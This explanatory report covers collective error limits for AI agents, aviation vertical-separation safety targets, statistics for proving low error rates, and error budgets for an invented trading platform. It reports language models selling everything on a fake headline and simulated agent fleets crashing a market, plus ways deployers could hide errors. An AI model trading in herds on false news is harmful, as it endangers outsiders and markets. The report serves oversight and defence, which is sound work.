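Financial authorities have worried about this for several years. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and react similarly under stress.

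According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank said publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents. These warnings describe how a crash might happen, but not how likely one is.

Wang and Saxena tested how many agents it would take to crash a market. They gave three language models a share position and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. They then simulated a market in which agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a second test, without a fake headline, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

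None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. A real market might have more buyers ready to step in, so 400 is not a safe threshold for a rule. But the experiment shows how a decision that is harmless for one agent can be dangerous when hundreds make it together.

### Dividing a collective limit

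A regulator that sets a limit for a whole market has to divide that limit among deployers. Suppose it allows three firms to cause a total of 12 harmful events a year.

| | Setting changes per year | People harmed per event | Equal shares | Shares by activity | Shares by potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50,000 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Firm B | 30,000 | 200 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Firm C | 20,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
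| People harmed per year, all firms | | | 5,200 | 3,720 | 2,250 |

Shares by activity are proportional to each firm's number of setting changes. If the firms' barriers are equally good, all three have the same permitted misconfiguration rate. Shares by potential harm let each firm harm the same number of people, so Firm C is allowed the fewest failures because its failures reach the most people.

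The regulator could also let firms trade their shares. Suppose Firm A can prevent one more event a year for $20,000, while Firm C would have to spend $200,000. If Firm C pays Firm A to prevent the event instead, the number of events stays at 12 and the two firms save $180,000 between them. But an event at Firm C harms ten times as many people as one at Firm A. If the shares counted people instead of events, Firm A would have to prevent ten events to free up one for Firm C, which would eliminate the saving.

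All four rules have to cope with new firms and with firms that hide things.

| Rule | When a new firm enters | What a firm can gain by hiding information |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each existing share falls, from 4 to 3 in the example | A firm that splits into several companies gets several shares |
| By activity | The newcomer has no record, so the regulator must rely on a forecast | A firm can claim more activity by splitting one change into many |
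| By potential harm | The regulator can assess the newcomer before it starts | A firm can understate how many people it could harm |
| Tradable | The newcomer has to buy from rivals, who may refuse to sell | Each failure that a firm hides leaves it with a share to sell |

Allocating shares by potential harm seems best. The regulator can make it hard for firms to understate that harm by basing each share on the most harm that the firm's hard limits, such as a maximum payment size, allow, instead of on the firm's own forecast. It should also keep part of the collective limit in reserve so that it does not have to cut everyone's share when a new firm arrives.

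Trading makes sense only where the regulator can detect failures without relying on the firms. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which began in the 1990s, had continuous monitors in power-station chimneys, but few agents have comparable monitoring.

None of these rules deals with shared causes. If all three firms rent the same model and its supplier releases a faulty update, they could all exceed their shares on the same day after years of staying well below them. The regulator would have to set aside part of the limit for shared causes and hold the supplier to it.

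### The airspace precedent

Aviation has had a collective limit of this kind for decades. At high altitude, aircraft used to fly at least 2,000 feet apart vertically because altimeters become less accurate as the air thins. Since 1997, regions have reduced this separation to 1,000 feet between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which makes room for more aircraft. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets out the rules in its *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012).

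The manual gives two limits, each known as a target level of safety. Errors in how aircraft hold their height may cause at most 2.5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour. The limit for all causes of lost vertical separation, including mistakes by pilots and controllers, is 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour. A collision counts as two accidents, so the overall limit allows one collision in 400 million flight hours.

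The first target was negotiated after national studies had produced values from 10^-9 to 10^-8, mostly by projecting past accident data forward and assigning part of the total risk to height errors. Planners for the North Atlantic region added the overall target later because they thought human errors deserved at least as much attention as technical ones.

To get from the technical target to an allowed error rate, ICAO divides it by exposure. It assumes that an aircraft meets oncoming traffic at the next level 2.5 times an hour, with a 0.058 chance each time that the two overlap sideways. Multiplying these gives 0.145 dangerous passings an hour, so:

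allowed chance of losing the 1,000 feet = 2.5 × 10^-9 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 1.7 × 10^-8

Since nobody can easily measure something so rare, ICAO also limits smaller errors:

| Height error | Largest permitted share |
|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 1 in 500 |
| More than 500 feet | 1 in 286,000 |
| More than 650 feet | 1 in 6.25 million |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1 in 59 million |

ICAO applies these limits to all aircraft together and does not give each airline a share. Every flight hour has the same allowance, so this is close to dividing the limit by activity, and the number of accidents allowed per year grows with traffic.

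Similar behaviour can also be dangerous in aviation. ICAO warns that once two aircraft have lost vertical separation, more accurate sideways navigation makes a collision more likely, because both are closer to the exact centre of the same route.

#### Monitoring

Ground stations and other equipment measure an aircraft's true height and compare it with the height of its assigned level. Controllers must report every deviation of 300 feet or more, even if it caused no danger. A regional monitoring agency looks for the cause of each deviation and calculates the total risk. The region reviews its safety every year. If an aircraft's error is too large and the investigation doesn't resolve it, the national authority may suspend or withdraw the operator's approval.

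Many of the deviations happen when one control centre hands an aircraft over to another. These handover errors made up 458 of the 813 large deviations across Asia in 2025, according to ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026). *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), a notice from CAAM, Malaysia's aviation regulator, is about these errors.

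#### When a region exceeds the target

The manual tells the region's planning group to find the causes and bring the risk back down, but exceeding the target does not automatically restore the 2,000-foot separation. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026) gives the estimated risk in Pacific airspace in 2025 as 8.05 × 10^-9, well above the limit. Technical errors accounted for only 0.09 × 10^-9 of that. One deviation lasted 64 minutes. The response was a software change and refresher training for controllers.

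At the Pacific's traffic levels, a rate of 8.05 × 10^-9 means about one collision in 127 years, compared with one in 204 years at the limit. Counting height errors revealed the problem, because collisions are too rare to have revealed it in time.

The risk on the busy routes between Hawaii and the American mainland was 6.4 × 10^-9, also above the target, although it had fallen by 57% in a year. Deviations had risen from 40 to 42, but their duration had halved.

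ICAO's monitoring groups keep a list of "hot spots" where errors cluster. A hot spot can stay on the list until the control centres finish their improvements, even if reported errors have already fallen. The boundary between the Mumbai and Sanaa centres had no reported deviations in 2025 but is still on the list. This rule is sensible for agents too, because a year without reported errors may be due to luck.

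#### New entrants and missing reports

Aircraft need approval before they enter this airspace, and the monitoring agencies group them by type because aircraft of the same type can share a height error. When the Gulfstream G800 entered service in late 2025, it got its own monitoring group, although it has the same engines and wings as the G700. A regulator of agents could likewise give each new model or template its own monitoring group.

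ICAO also warns regions against using up their safety margin. If the current aircraft hold their height better than the standard requires, a region may be tempted to allow more traffic. But new aircraft only have to meet the standard, so the margin may disappear as they join the fleet.

Concealment is harder to deal with. The monitoring agency for much of Asia had received no data from Afghanistan since August 2021 and no deviation reports from Myanmar for 2025, and it proposed listing both as deficient. Several other control centres had reported no deviations, which the agency thought might indicate under-reporting.

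According to ICAO's meeting report, Indonesian airspace had one reported deviation for every 4,300 flight hours in 2025, while the neighbouring Southeast Asian airspace had one for every 89,000. Indonesia may have had more errors, or its controllers may have been more willing to report them. A control centre that reports no deviations doesn't add to the estimated operational risk, so underreporting can make a region appear to meet its target.

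In aviation, radar can at least catch height errors that an airline fails to report. A regulator of trading agents could use an exchange's order records in the same way. For agents that work inside a company's own systems, a regulator would have to arrange independent access to the logs before relying on a collective limit.

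## How to show that an error rate has been met

An agent that has gone a month without a wrong setting may be very reliable or may just have been lucky. Finding out which takes more data than most people would guess, especially when the limit is strict, so access to a deployer's logs isn't enough by itself to show whether its agents meet the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose every configuration opportunity carries the same chance p of a wrong setting, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting n settings right in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

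(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If an agent completes n trials without a misconfiguration, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without an error. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

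To show an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a deployer therefore needs about 30,000 configurations without an error. The invented deployer, which makes 20,000 changes a year, would need 18 months. Showing that agents meet a limit of 10^-7 per hour, the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, takes 30 million error-free hours, or 3.4 years for 1,000 agents that run continuously. The trading firm that changes its order limit four times a year, and may get no more than one change in 2,000 wrong, would need 1,500 years.

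An error during the test makes it longer:

| Errors seen | 95% upper bound | Opportunities needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |

A single error in 30,000 changes raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the deployer needs another 17,000 changes without an error to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000. Looser limits are much easier to test, but the deployer still has to do better than the limit to show that it has met it. For example, a limit of 1 in 200 is equivalent to 100 errors in 20,000 changes, but a deployer with more than 83 errors has not shown that it complies.

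Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give three conditions for using this arithmetic on software. The chance of failure must stay constant, somebody must notice every failure, and the distribution of future inputs must be identical to that of the inputs in the records. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs that never appears in ordinary operating records. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail despite its perfect record. Few agents come close to meeting these conditions, so the rule of three gives only a minimum for the evidence a deployer needs.

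### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued that year that testing alone could not establish such low rates.

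The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

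In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected that testing need not be limited to a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but by then the cars are in general use and the public has been exposed to the risk. Large fleets can confirm a low error rate after release, but that doesn't help a regulator that has to decide beforehand.

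Barriers are often easier to test than cars. Butler and Finelli's waiting time depends on how many inputs a system handles in operation and how long each takes to test. If their system received one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A program that checks one delivery schedule a day fits this case, which Butler and Finelli dismiss because flight controls can't be slowed down. The oxygen checker is allowed to miss 0.4% of dangerous errors, so it must pass 750 tests without a miss. Its deployer could run them in an afternoon if the mistakes in the test schedules resemble real ones and someone knows the right answer for each schedule.

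### Getting by with less testing

An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count that knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask mainly for a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious design goal ε. They then calculate the result from the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits. After a clean test, this puts all the remaining doubt just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. For 95% confidence, the number of clean trials is:

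n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design goal of one in a million:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean changes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

In the driving example, 90% confidence reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million, and 10% confidence raises them to 476 million. The reduction is only as well justified as the 90%. To support such confidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety system that can stop the car. A deployer could similarly verify a hard order limit, but could hardly verify a language model. Failures also greatly increase the testing required under this method. For one claim Zhao and colleagues examined, a single death raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an analyst who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

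Another option is to split the target. Ciuffo and colleagues allow a manufacturer to divide its acceptance criterion into parts and test each one, if harm requires several independent failures at once. Showing that a single barrier misses at most one error in a million takes three million tests without a miss. Two independent barriers that each miss at most one error in a thousand meet the same target, and showing this takes 3,000 such tests per barrier. But if just 1% of each barrier's misses come from a shared cause, both barriers miss the same error about once in 100,000, which is ten times the target rate.

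Testing can't easily show that barriers fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The case for independence has to come from the design, such as barriers that use different data and have different maintainers.

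Simulation can supply more trials. Ciuffo and colleagues describe sampling many simulated situations and weighting each by how often it occurs in practice, or running new software against complete records of past trips. The results are only as good as the simulated situations and the estimates of how often each occurs.

An agent's deployer can replay past requests in the same way, and the computing is affordable. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations for $8.25 with one model and $203.61 with another, so 30,000 replays would cost roughly $600 to $15,000. Judging 30,000 answers would probably cost more. Each situation also needs several runs, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. When the lab repeated situations three times and made the models pick a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of them and two Qwen models in 90%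 to 95%, though a different choice isn't necessarily a wrong one.

The remaining option is to deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with limited use and expands as safe operation accumulates. For example, 3,000 error-free changes put the bound on the error rate at 1 in 1,000, so the chance of an error in the next 50 changes is at most about 5%. This assumes that the large fleet will behave like the small one, but a trial of 40 agents won't reveal a market crash that takes 400 agents to cause.

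### When the model or prompt changes

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use would let driverless cars learn faster and become safer sooner. This learning complicates the statistics, because data from earlier miles doesn't quite reflect how a car drives after it has learned something.

Agents change even more often. If the hypothetical deployer revises its prompt template 12 times a year, there are about 1,700 setting changes between revisions. If each revision resets the count, the deployer cannot show an error rate below about 1 in 560, however good its agents are.

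The old evidence still counts for something if the new version is probably no worse, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. An assessor who is 99% certain needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking that the old version met its design goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

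Rabanser and colleagues found that merely rewording a request can make an agent perform worse, so a deployer would find it hard to justify 99% certainty about a new prompt.

 

A deployer that counts errors by type can keep some of its evidence when it revises a template. A new template doesn't affect how often staff mistype a spending limit, so the record of those errors remains valid. The deployer would restart the count only for the kinds of error that the revision could affect. This requires a log of which version was in use each time, as Salako and Muhammad recommend for cars.

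### When errors come in clusters

The rule of three treats 30,000 settings as 30,000 separate pieces of evidence. Barton and colleagues found that treating their trading positions this way made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share a market. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the effective sample was about a sixth (1/2.5²) of its apparent size.

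If the same factor applied to configuration errors, 30,000 clean changes would be worth 4,800, and the bound would be 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 10,000. The deployer would need about 187,000 clean changes to make up for it. The lab's factor comes from trading results, so a deployer has to work out its own. For groups of equal size c, the formula is:

apparent sample ÷ effective sample = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

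where ρ is the correlation between two members of the same group. Even a small ρ matters in large groups. The second fleet closed about 136 positions a day, and with groups of that size a correlation of 0.04 is enough to produce the factor of 6.25.

Adding agents doesn't help show that faults in a shared template are rare. A thousand agents that run for 30 days without an error provide 30,000 clean agent-days, but only 30 days of evidence about the template, so the upper bound on template failures is one day in ten. Showing that the rate is at most the one day in 100,000 from the previous section would take more than 800 years, so the deployer has to base its case on how often it changes the template and how well its checks catch bad versions.

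Barton and colleagues now use the market day, not the single trade, as their unit of evidence. A deployer could likewise use the day, the batch of changes or the template version. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to dependent trials, which covers cases where one failure changes the chance of another straight afterwards.

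### Errors that nobody counts

An error that nobody notices goes into the log as a success. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed although the system that carried them reported success, because the error message was inside a reply marked as delivered. If a deployer detects only a share s of its errors, a clean record supports a weaker bound:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

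With 30,000 changes and half the errors detected, the bound is 1 in 5,000.

Vague failure records can also make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between these errors, and they show that even cautious attempts to use such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. When a monitor intervenes, someone also has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, since a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake.

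An auditor can estimate s by planting known faults. Suppose the auditor slips 40 wrong settings into the review queue, blocked from taking effect, and the reviewers catch 30. That suggests they catch 75% of errors. If they also found 60 real errors, the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, so they missed around 20. With only 40 planted faults, the total could plausibly be from about 70 to 100. The planted faults also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and some real faults, such as an instruction that a model will misread, are harder to plant than a misplaced decimal point.

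Double review needs no planted faults. Two people check the same 10,000 changes without seeing each other's results, and the auditor compares their lists using capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose A finds 40 errors, B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B caught 24 of A's 40, or 60%, so B's 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which makes 50. Together they found 46, so about four got past both. The estimated misconfiguration rate is 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200.

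The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same errors. If another 50 wrong settings looked normal to both, the calculation would not change. Two AI reviewers built on one model might produce identical lists of 40 errors, and the estimated number of missed errors would then be zero.

A random audit can find errors of this kind. The auditor picks settings at random from those nobody has flagged, asks the owner what they meant, and checks what the agent is actually running. Suppose the invented deployer knows of 100 errors in 20,000 changes, and an auditor examines 500 of the other 19,900 and finds two more. At that rate, there would be about 80 unknown errors, and the true error rate would be about 1 in 111. Because the sample is small, the number of unknown errors could be as high as 250. Comparing the instructions in use with the owner's current ones would have exposed the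 agent that traded for three weeks on deleted strategy text.

Near-miss reports let a deployer count the errors that a barrier stopped as well as those that caused harm. The hypothetical deployer causes one harmful event every two years but makes ten dangerous errors a year, so including near misses provides evidence twenty times as fast. Near misses are a good guide to harm only if the errors that get through resemble the ones that the barrier stops. A rise in reports may also mean that staff are more willing to report, so the deployer shouldn't punish people for a high count.

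### Who should hold the data

Deployers who must meet an error limit have a reason not to look too hard for their own errors. People under-report even without such a limit. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of American driving and an estimated true figure of 382.

A deployer can also mislead a regulator by choosing when the count begins, even if it hides no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of making 30,000 changes without an error. If its deployer can restart the count after each failure without telling the regulator, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one clean run. Barton and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their own work, where a measure of statistical significance rose from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.0277 as they kept checking it. The deployer should therefore register the start date, the length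 of the test and the definition of an error before the test begins.

An outside body should hold the record used to decide whether the deployer has met its limit. Software would send that body each setting change as it happened, with the version in force, before anyone knew whether the setting was right. The same body would choose the audit samples and keep the list of planted faults, since reviewers who know which faults are planted can catch all of them. The deployer would keep a full copy of the record because it has to find and fix the errors.

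Some logs contain customer data or trade secrets that should not leave the company. The deployer could keep these logs and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The outside body could then ask for any day's records and check that they were unaltered. A fingerprint can't reveal an error that the software never recorded, so the auditors would still need access to the running agents.

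## Building and running an error budget, with a worked example

A deployer that counts its agents' errors also has to decide how to respond when they increase. Many software companies decide this in advance by setting an error budget, which specifies how much failure is allowed over a given period and what happens once that amount is used up. Google's site reliability engineers popularized the idea, but they designed it for failures that mostly annoy Google's own users, so it needs several changes before it can protect anyone else.

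### How Google uses error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's 2016 book on reliability, starts from a conflict between two groups of staff. Developers want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers want fewer changes because every change is risky. An error budget gives both groups the same number to work from:

1. Product managers set a target, such as 99.9% availability.
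2. A monitoring system measures how the service actually performs.
3. Whatever failure the target still permits is the remaining budget.
4. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains.

A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage in 30 days, according to Google's *Availability Table*. Since a large service is rarely down everywhere at once, Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. For a service that receives a million requests in four weeks, the same target allows 1,000 failures.

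The burn rate measures how fast a service is using its budget:

burn rate = actual error rate ÷ allowed error rate

| Error rate with a 99.9% target | Burn rate | Time until the budget is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 30 days |
| 0.2% | 2 | 15 days |
| 1% | 10 | 3 days |
| 100% | 1,000 | 43 minutes |

Google's chapter *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or targets) recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. It recommends leaving slower losses, such as 10% in three days, for the next working day.

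Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes what the team running an invented game service does when its error budget runs out. The team stops all releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one fix top priority. Stopping releases makes sense at Google because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of its outages.

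### What goes wrong when outsiders bear the harm

A simple error budget treats all failures alike, which Google says can be a mistake. It gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the problem while the app keeps running, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it is appropriate to take the whole service down.

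*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the error budget to decisions by AI agents. It would count invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns in the same budget as conventional failures. Overspending on computing could then use up as much of the budget as emptying a stranger's account.

It also matters who chooses the target. Google wants a service's risk to match what "the business is willing to bear". In its example, a service earns $1 million, and raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. This calculation takes some account of users, because unhappy users may leave and reduce revenue. But it omits the losses of a stranger harmed by a trading agent, because the stranger doesn't bring in revenue.

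*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as "a budgeted privilege" and subtracts the expected loss from failures when it compares ways of doing a task. It has the same weakness, because the organisation that runs the agent decides how much weight that loss gets. Google's teams can even loosen their target if they are having trouble launching features, which would be indefensible if other people bore the harm from the failures.

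Operators should not treat unused budget as permission to cause more harm. If a trading platform has harmed fewer people than its limit allows by November, it should not take more risks in December to use up the difference. Google's availability targets work differently. Google views such a target as "both a minimum and a maximum", since extra reliability costs money and slows development, and it lets developers take more risks when plenty of budget is left. *Service Level Objectives* describes how Google sensibly planned outages of an internal service called Chubby, which had been so reliable that other teams were depending on it too much.

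A budget that counts only outages can miss wrong settings that have not yet caused one. Google's Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe a program that trims unused computing quotas. In 2021 it received an incorrect usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too low. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the new quota then caused a major outage. A budget that counted only downtime would have shown no problem during those weeks. An agent's budget should therefore count misconfigurations, including those that have not yet caused harm.

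### A budget for an invented trading platform

Suppose a platform runs 1,000 trading agents and reconfigures each of them once a week, which makes 52,000 configurations a year. A regulator will tolerate a serious loss to outsiders once in 100 years. Of the platform's misconfigurations, 5% are dangerous, and a hard order limit outside the agents fails to stop 1% of those. All these numbers are invented. Rearranging the harm equation gives the allowed misconfiguration rate:

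m = H ÷ (N × d × b) = 0.01 ÷ (52,000 × 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00038

That is about 3.8 in 10,000, or 20 errors a year. On average one of the 20 is dangerous, and the order limit stops 99 out of 100 dangerous errors, which leaves one serious loss a century.

Without the order limit, b is 1 and the allowed rate falls to 1 in 260,000, or one error every five years. The evidence on settings made by hand suggests that a written procedure and an independent checker can achieve an error rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The platform's allowed rate of 1 in 2,600 is within that range, but 1 in 260,000 is far below it.

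#### What it takes to verify

By the rule of three, the platform needs 7,800 configurations without an error to show that its error rate is within the limit, which takes about eight weeks. Without the order limit, it would need 780,000, which would take fifteen years. Confirming that the order limit fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests without a failure, which the platform could run in a day by sending deliberately oversized orders from a test account. If those orders resemble the real errors, about eight weeks of error-free configurations are enough, instead of fifteen years.

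The platform is likely to pass the eight-week test only if its error rate is well below the limit. A fleet's chance of eight clean weeks is 22% at half the allowed rate and 74% at a tenth of it.

The 5% figure is harder to verify. If the platform examines 100 past errors and finds five dangerous ones, the true share could be about 10%, which would halve the budget to ten errors a year. At 20 errors a year, collecting 100 takes five years. The platform could speed this up by including errors that reviewers caught before they took effect, provided those are about as dangerous as the ones that got through.

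#### How much the inputs matter

| Input | Starting value | Ten times stricter or worse | Errors allowed per year | Ten times looser or better | Errors allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable serious losses | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 2 | 1 in 10 years | 200 |
| Share of errors that are dangerous | 5% | 50% | 2 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Share of dangerous errors that the order limit misses | 1% | 10% | 2 | 0.1% | 200 |
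| Configurations per year | 52,000 | 520,000 | 20 | 5,200 | 20 |

The number of configurations changes the allowed rate but not the allowed number of errors, because N cancels out:

errors allowed per year = H ÷ (d × b)

The verification time depends only on the number of errors allowed per year. A budget of two errors a year takes a year and a half of error-free operation to verify, and a budget of 200 takes five or six days. If the first three inputs were all ten times worse, the budget would be one error in 50 years, which would take 150 years to verify. So it matters a great deal whether the regulator has checked the inputs or simply accepted the platform's estimates.

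#### Adding a shared template

The calculation so far assumes that errors affect one agent at a time. Now suppose that all 1,000 agents share a prompt template, which the platform revises 12 times a year. If one revision in 200 is wrong and 5% of the wrong ones are dangerous, a dangerous template goes live 0.003 times a year on average.

The order limit does little to stop this kind of failure, because 1,000 agents can each send an order just below it. With b set at 1, only 12 changes a year would lead to a serious loss every 333 years, which is 30% of the rate the regulator will tolerate. If this risk came out of the same budget, the platform could make only 14 other errors a year.

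A separate limit makes more sense, since a bad template could harm far more people than a single agent could. Suppose the regulator allows one such event in 1,000 years. The platform would have to get no more than one revision in 600 wrong, and showing this would take 150 years of clean revisions. It would do better to try each revision on ten agents first. If the trial catches nine out of ten bad templates, a dangerous one reaches the whole fleet about once in 3,300 years. The platform can support the nine-in-ten figure by planting 30 faulty templates and showing that the trial catches all of them.

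### Turning the number into operating rules

The platform should keep separate budgets for errors of different severity. If it makes 15 errors in a year and five are dangerous, it is within its total budget of 20 but creates five times the tolerable risk.

| Kind of error | Allowance in any 12 months | What the platform does when it exceeds the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act that a barrier could block | 0 | Removes that permission from every agent |
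| Bad template that gets past the trial group | 0 | Restores the old template and stops revising it |
| Dangerous error | 2 | Halves the order limit and looks for a common cause |
| All misconfigurations of single agents | 20 | Stops agents from opening new positions |

The budget allows two dangerous errors a year, although the target average is one, because a fleet exactly on target will have three or more in about 8% of years. The platform should still investigate every dangerous error.

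The zero in the first row applies to acts such as withdrawing a customer's money. In the first DX Research Group fleet, Barton and colleagues gave the agents' software permission to swap tokens but not to withdraw funds, transfer ownership or change its own settings, so even a badly wrong instruction could not have made an agent empty an account. When a deployer can rule out an irreversible act this easily, there is no good reason to allow even one a year. Falzone and Treynor Sloss similarly argue that privacy breaches and lost data should have "error budgets of zero". Accidents can still happen under a zero budget, but the first one triggers the response. A mistaken trade of ordinary size is also irreversible, but it has to stay in the general budget because an order limit wouldn't block it.

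#### Alarms

Google's alarm thresholds do not work for a budget this small. One error uses 5% of the year's allowance, so a rule that pages an engineer when 5% is used within six hours would do so for every error. Google describes the same problem for a service that gets ten requests an hour, where a single failure uses about 14% of the 30-day budget under a 99.9% target. One of its remedies is to add artificial traffic. The equivalent for agents is to plant wrong settings and see whether the checks catch them.

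The platform also needs alarms for clusters of real errors:

| Alarm | Burn rate | How often it sounds if the fleet is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in a week | 7.8 | 1 week in 140 |
| 5 errors in four weeks | 3.3 | 1 four-week period in 49 |
| 10 errors in a quarter | 2 | 1 quarter in 31 |

If the error rate rose tenfold, the weekly alarm would have a 74% chance of sounding each week. If the rate only doubled, the quarterly alarm would sound in just over half of quarters, so the platform might not notice for months. With 20 errors a year, no choice of thresholds can detect small changes quickly.

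Chance also affects the yearly total. A fleet whose true rate is exactly at the limit will make more than 20 errors in 44% of years. To exceed 20 in only one year in twenty, the platform has to average about 14 errors a year. Google similarly advises its own teams to aim for a stricter target than the one they promise to users.

#### Reducing permissions

Stopping new releases, as Google does, would not be enough here. A misconfigured agent would keep trading under the wrong setting, and the stop might block the reconfiguration that would correct it. Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting autonomy instead, giving agents more freedom while plenty of budget remains and moving them back towards human review as it runs down. There is little practical experience with this. They scored 35 public deployments of agents on their own maturity scale, and all fell in the lowest band.

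For the invented platform, the steps might be:

| Errors in the past 12 months | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Agents trade normally |
| 15 to 17 | A second person checks every configuration |
| 18 to 20 | Agents may place orders of half the usual size |
| More than 20 | Agents may not open new positions |

Software should apply these steps automatically, because managers who are losing revenue will be tempted to wait. The count covers the past 12 months instead of the calendar year so that nobody gets a fresh allowance on 1 January.

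The platform also needs to be able to carry out each step. *Beyond Code Generation* treats human attention as a budget of its own, and at this scale it runs out quickly. Checking 1,000 configurations a week at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which two people can manage. But if each agent makes ten trades a day and a person spends a minute approving each one, the platform needs 21 people working full time on approvals, so it is more realistic to let the agents do less.

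The last step blocks new positions but does not make the agents sell what they hold, because 1,000 agents selling at once could cause the crash the safety rule is meant to prevent.

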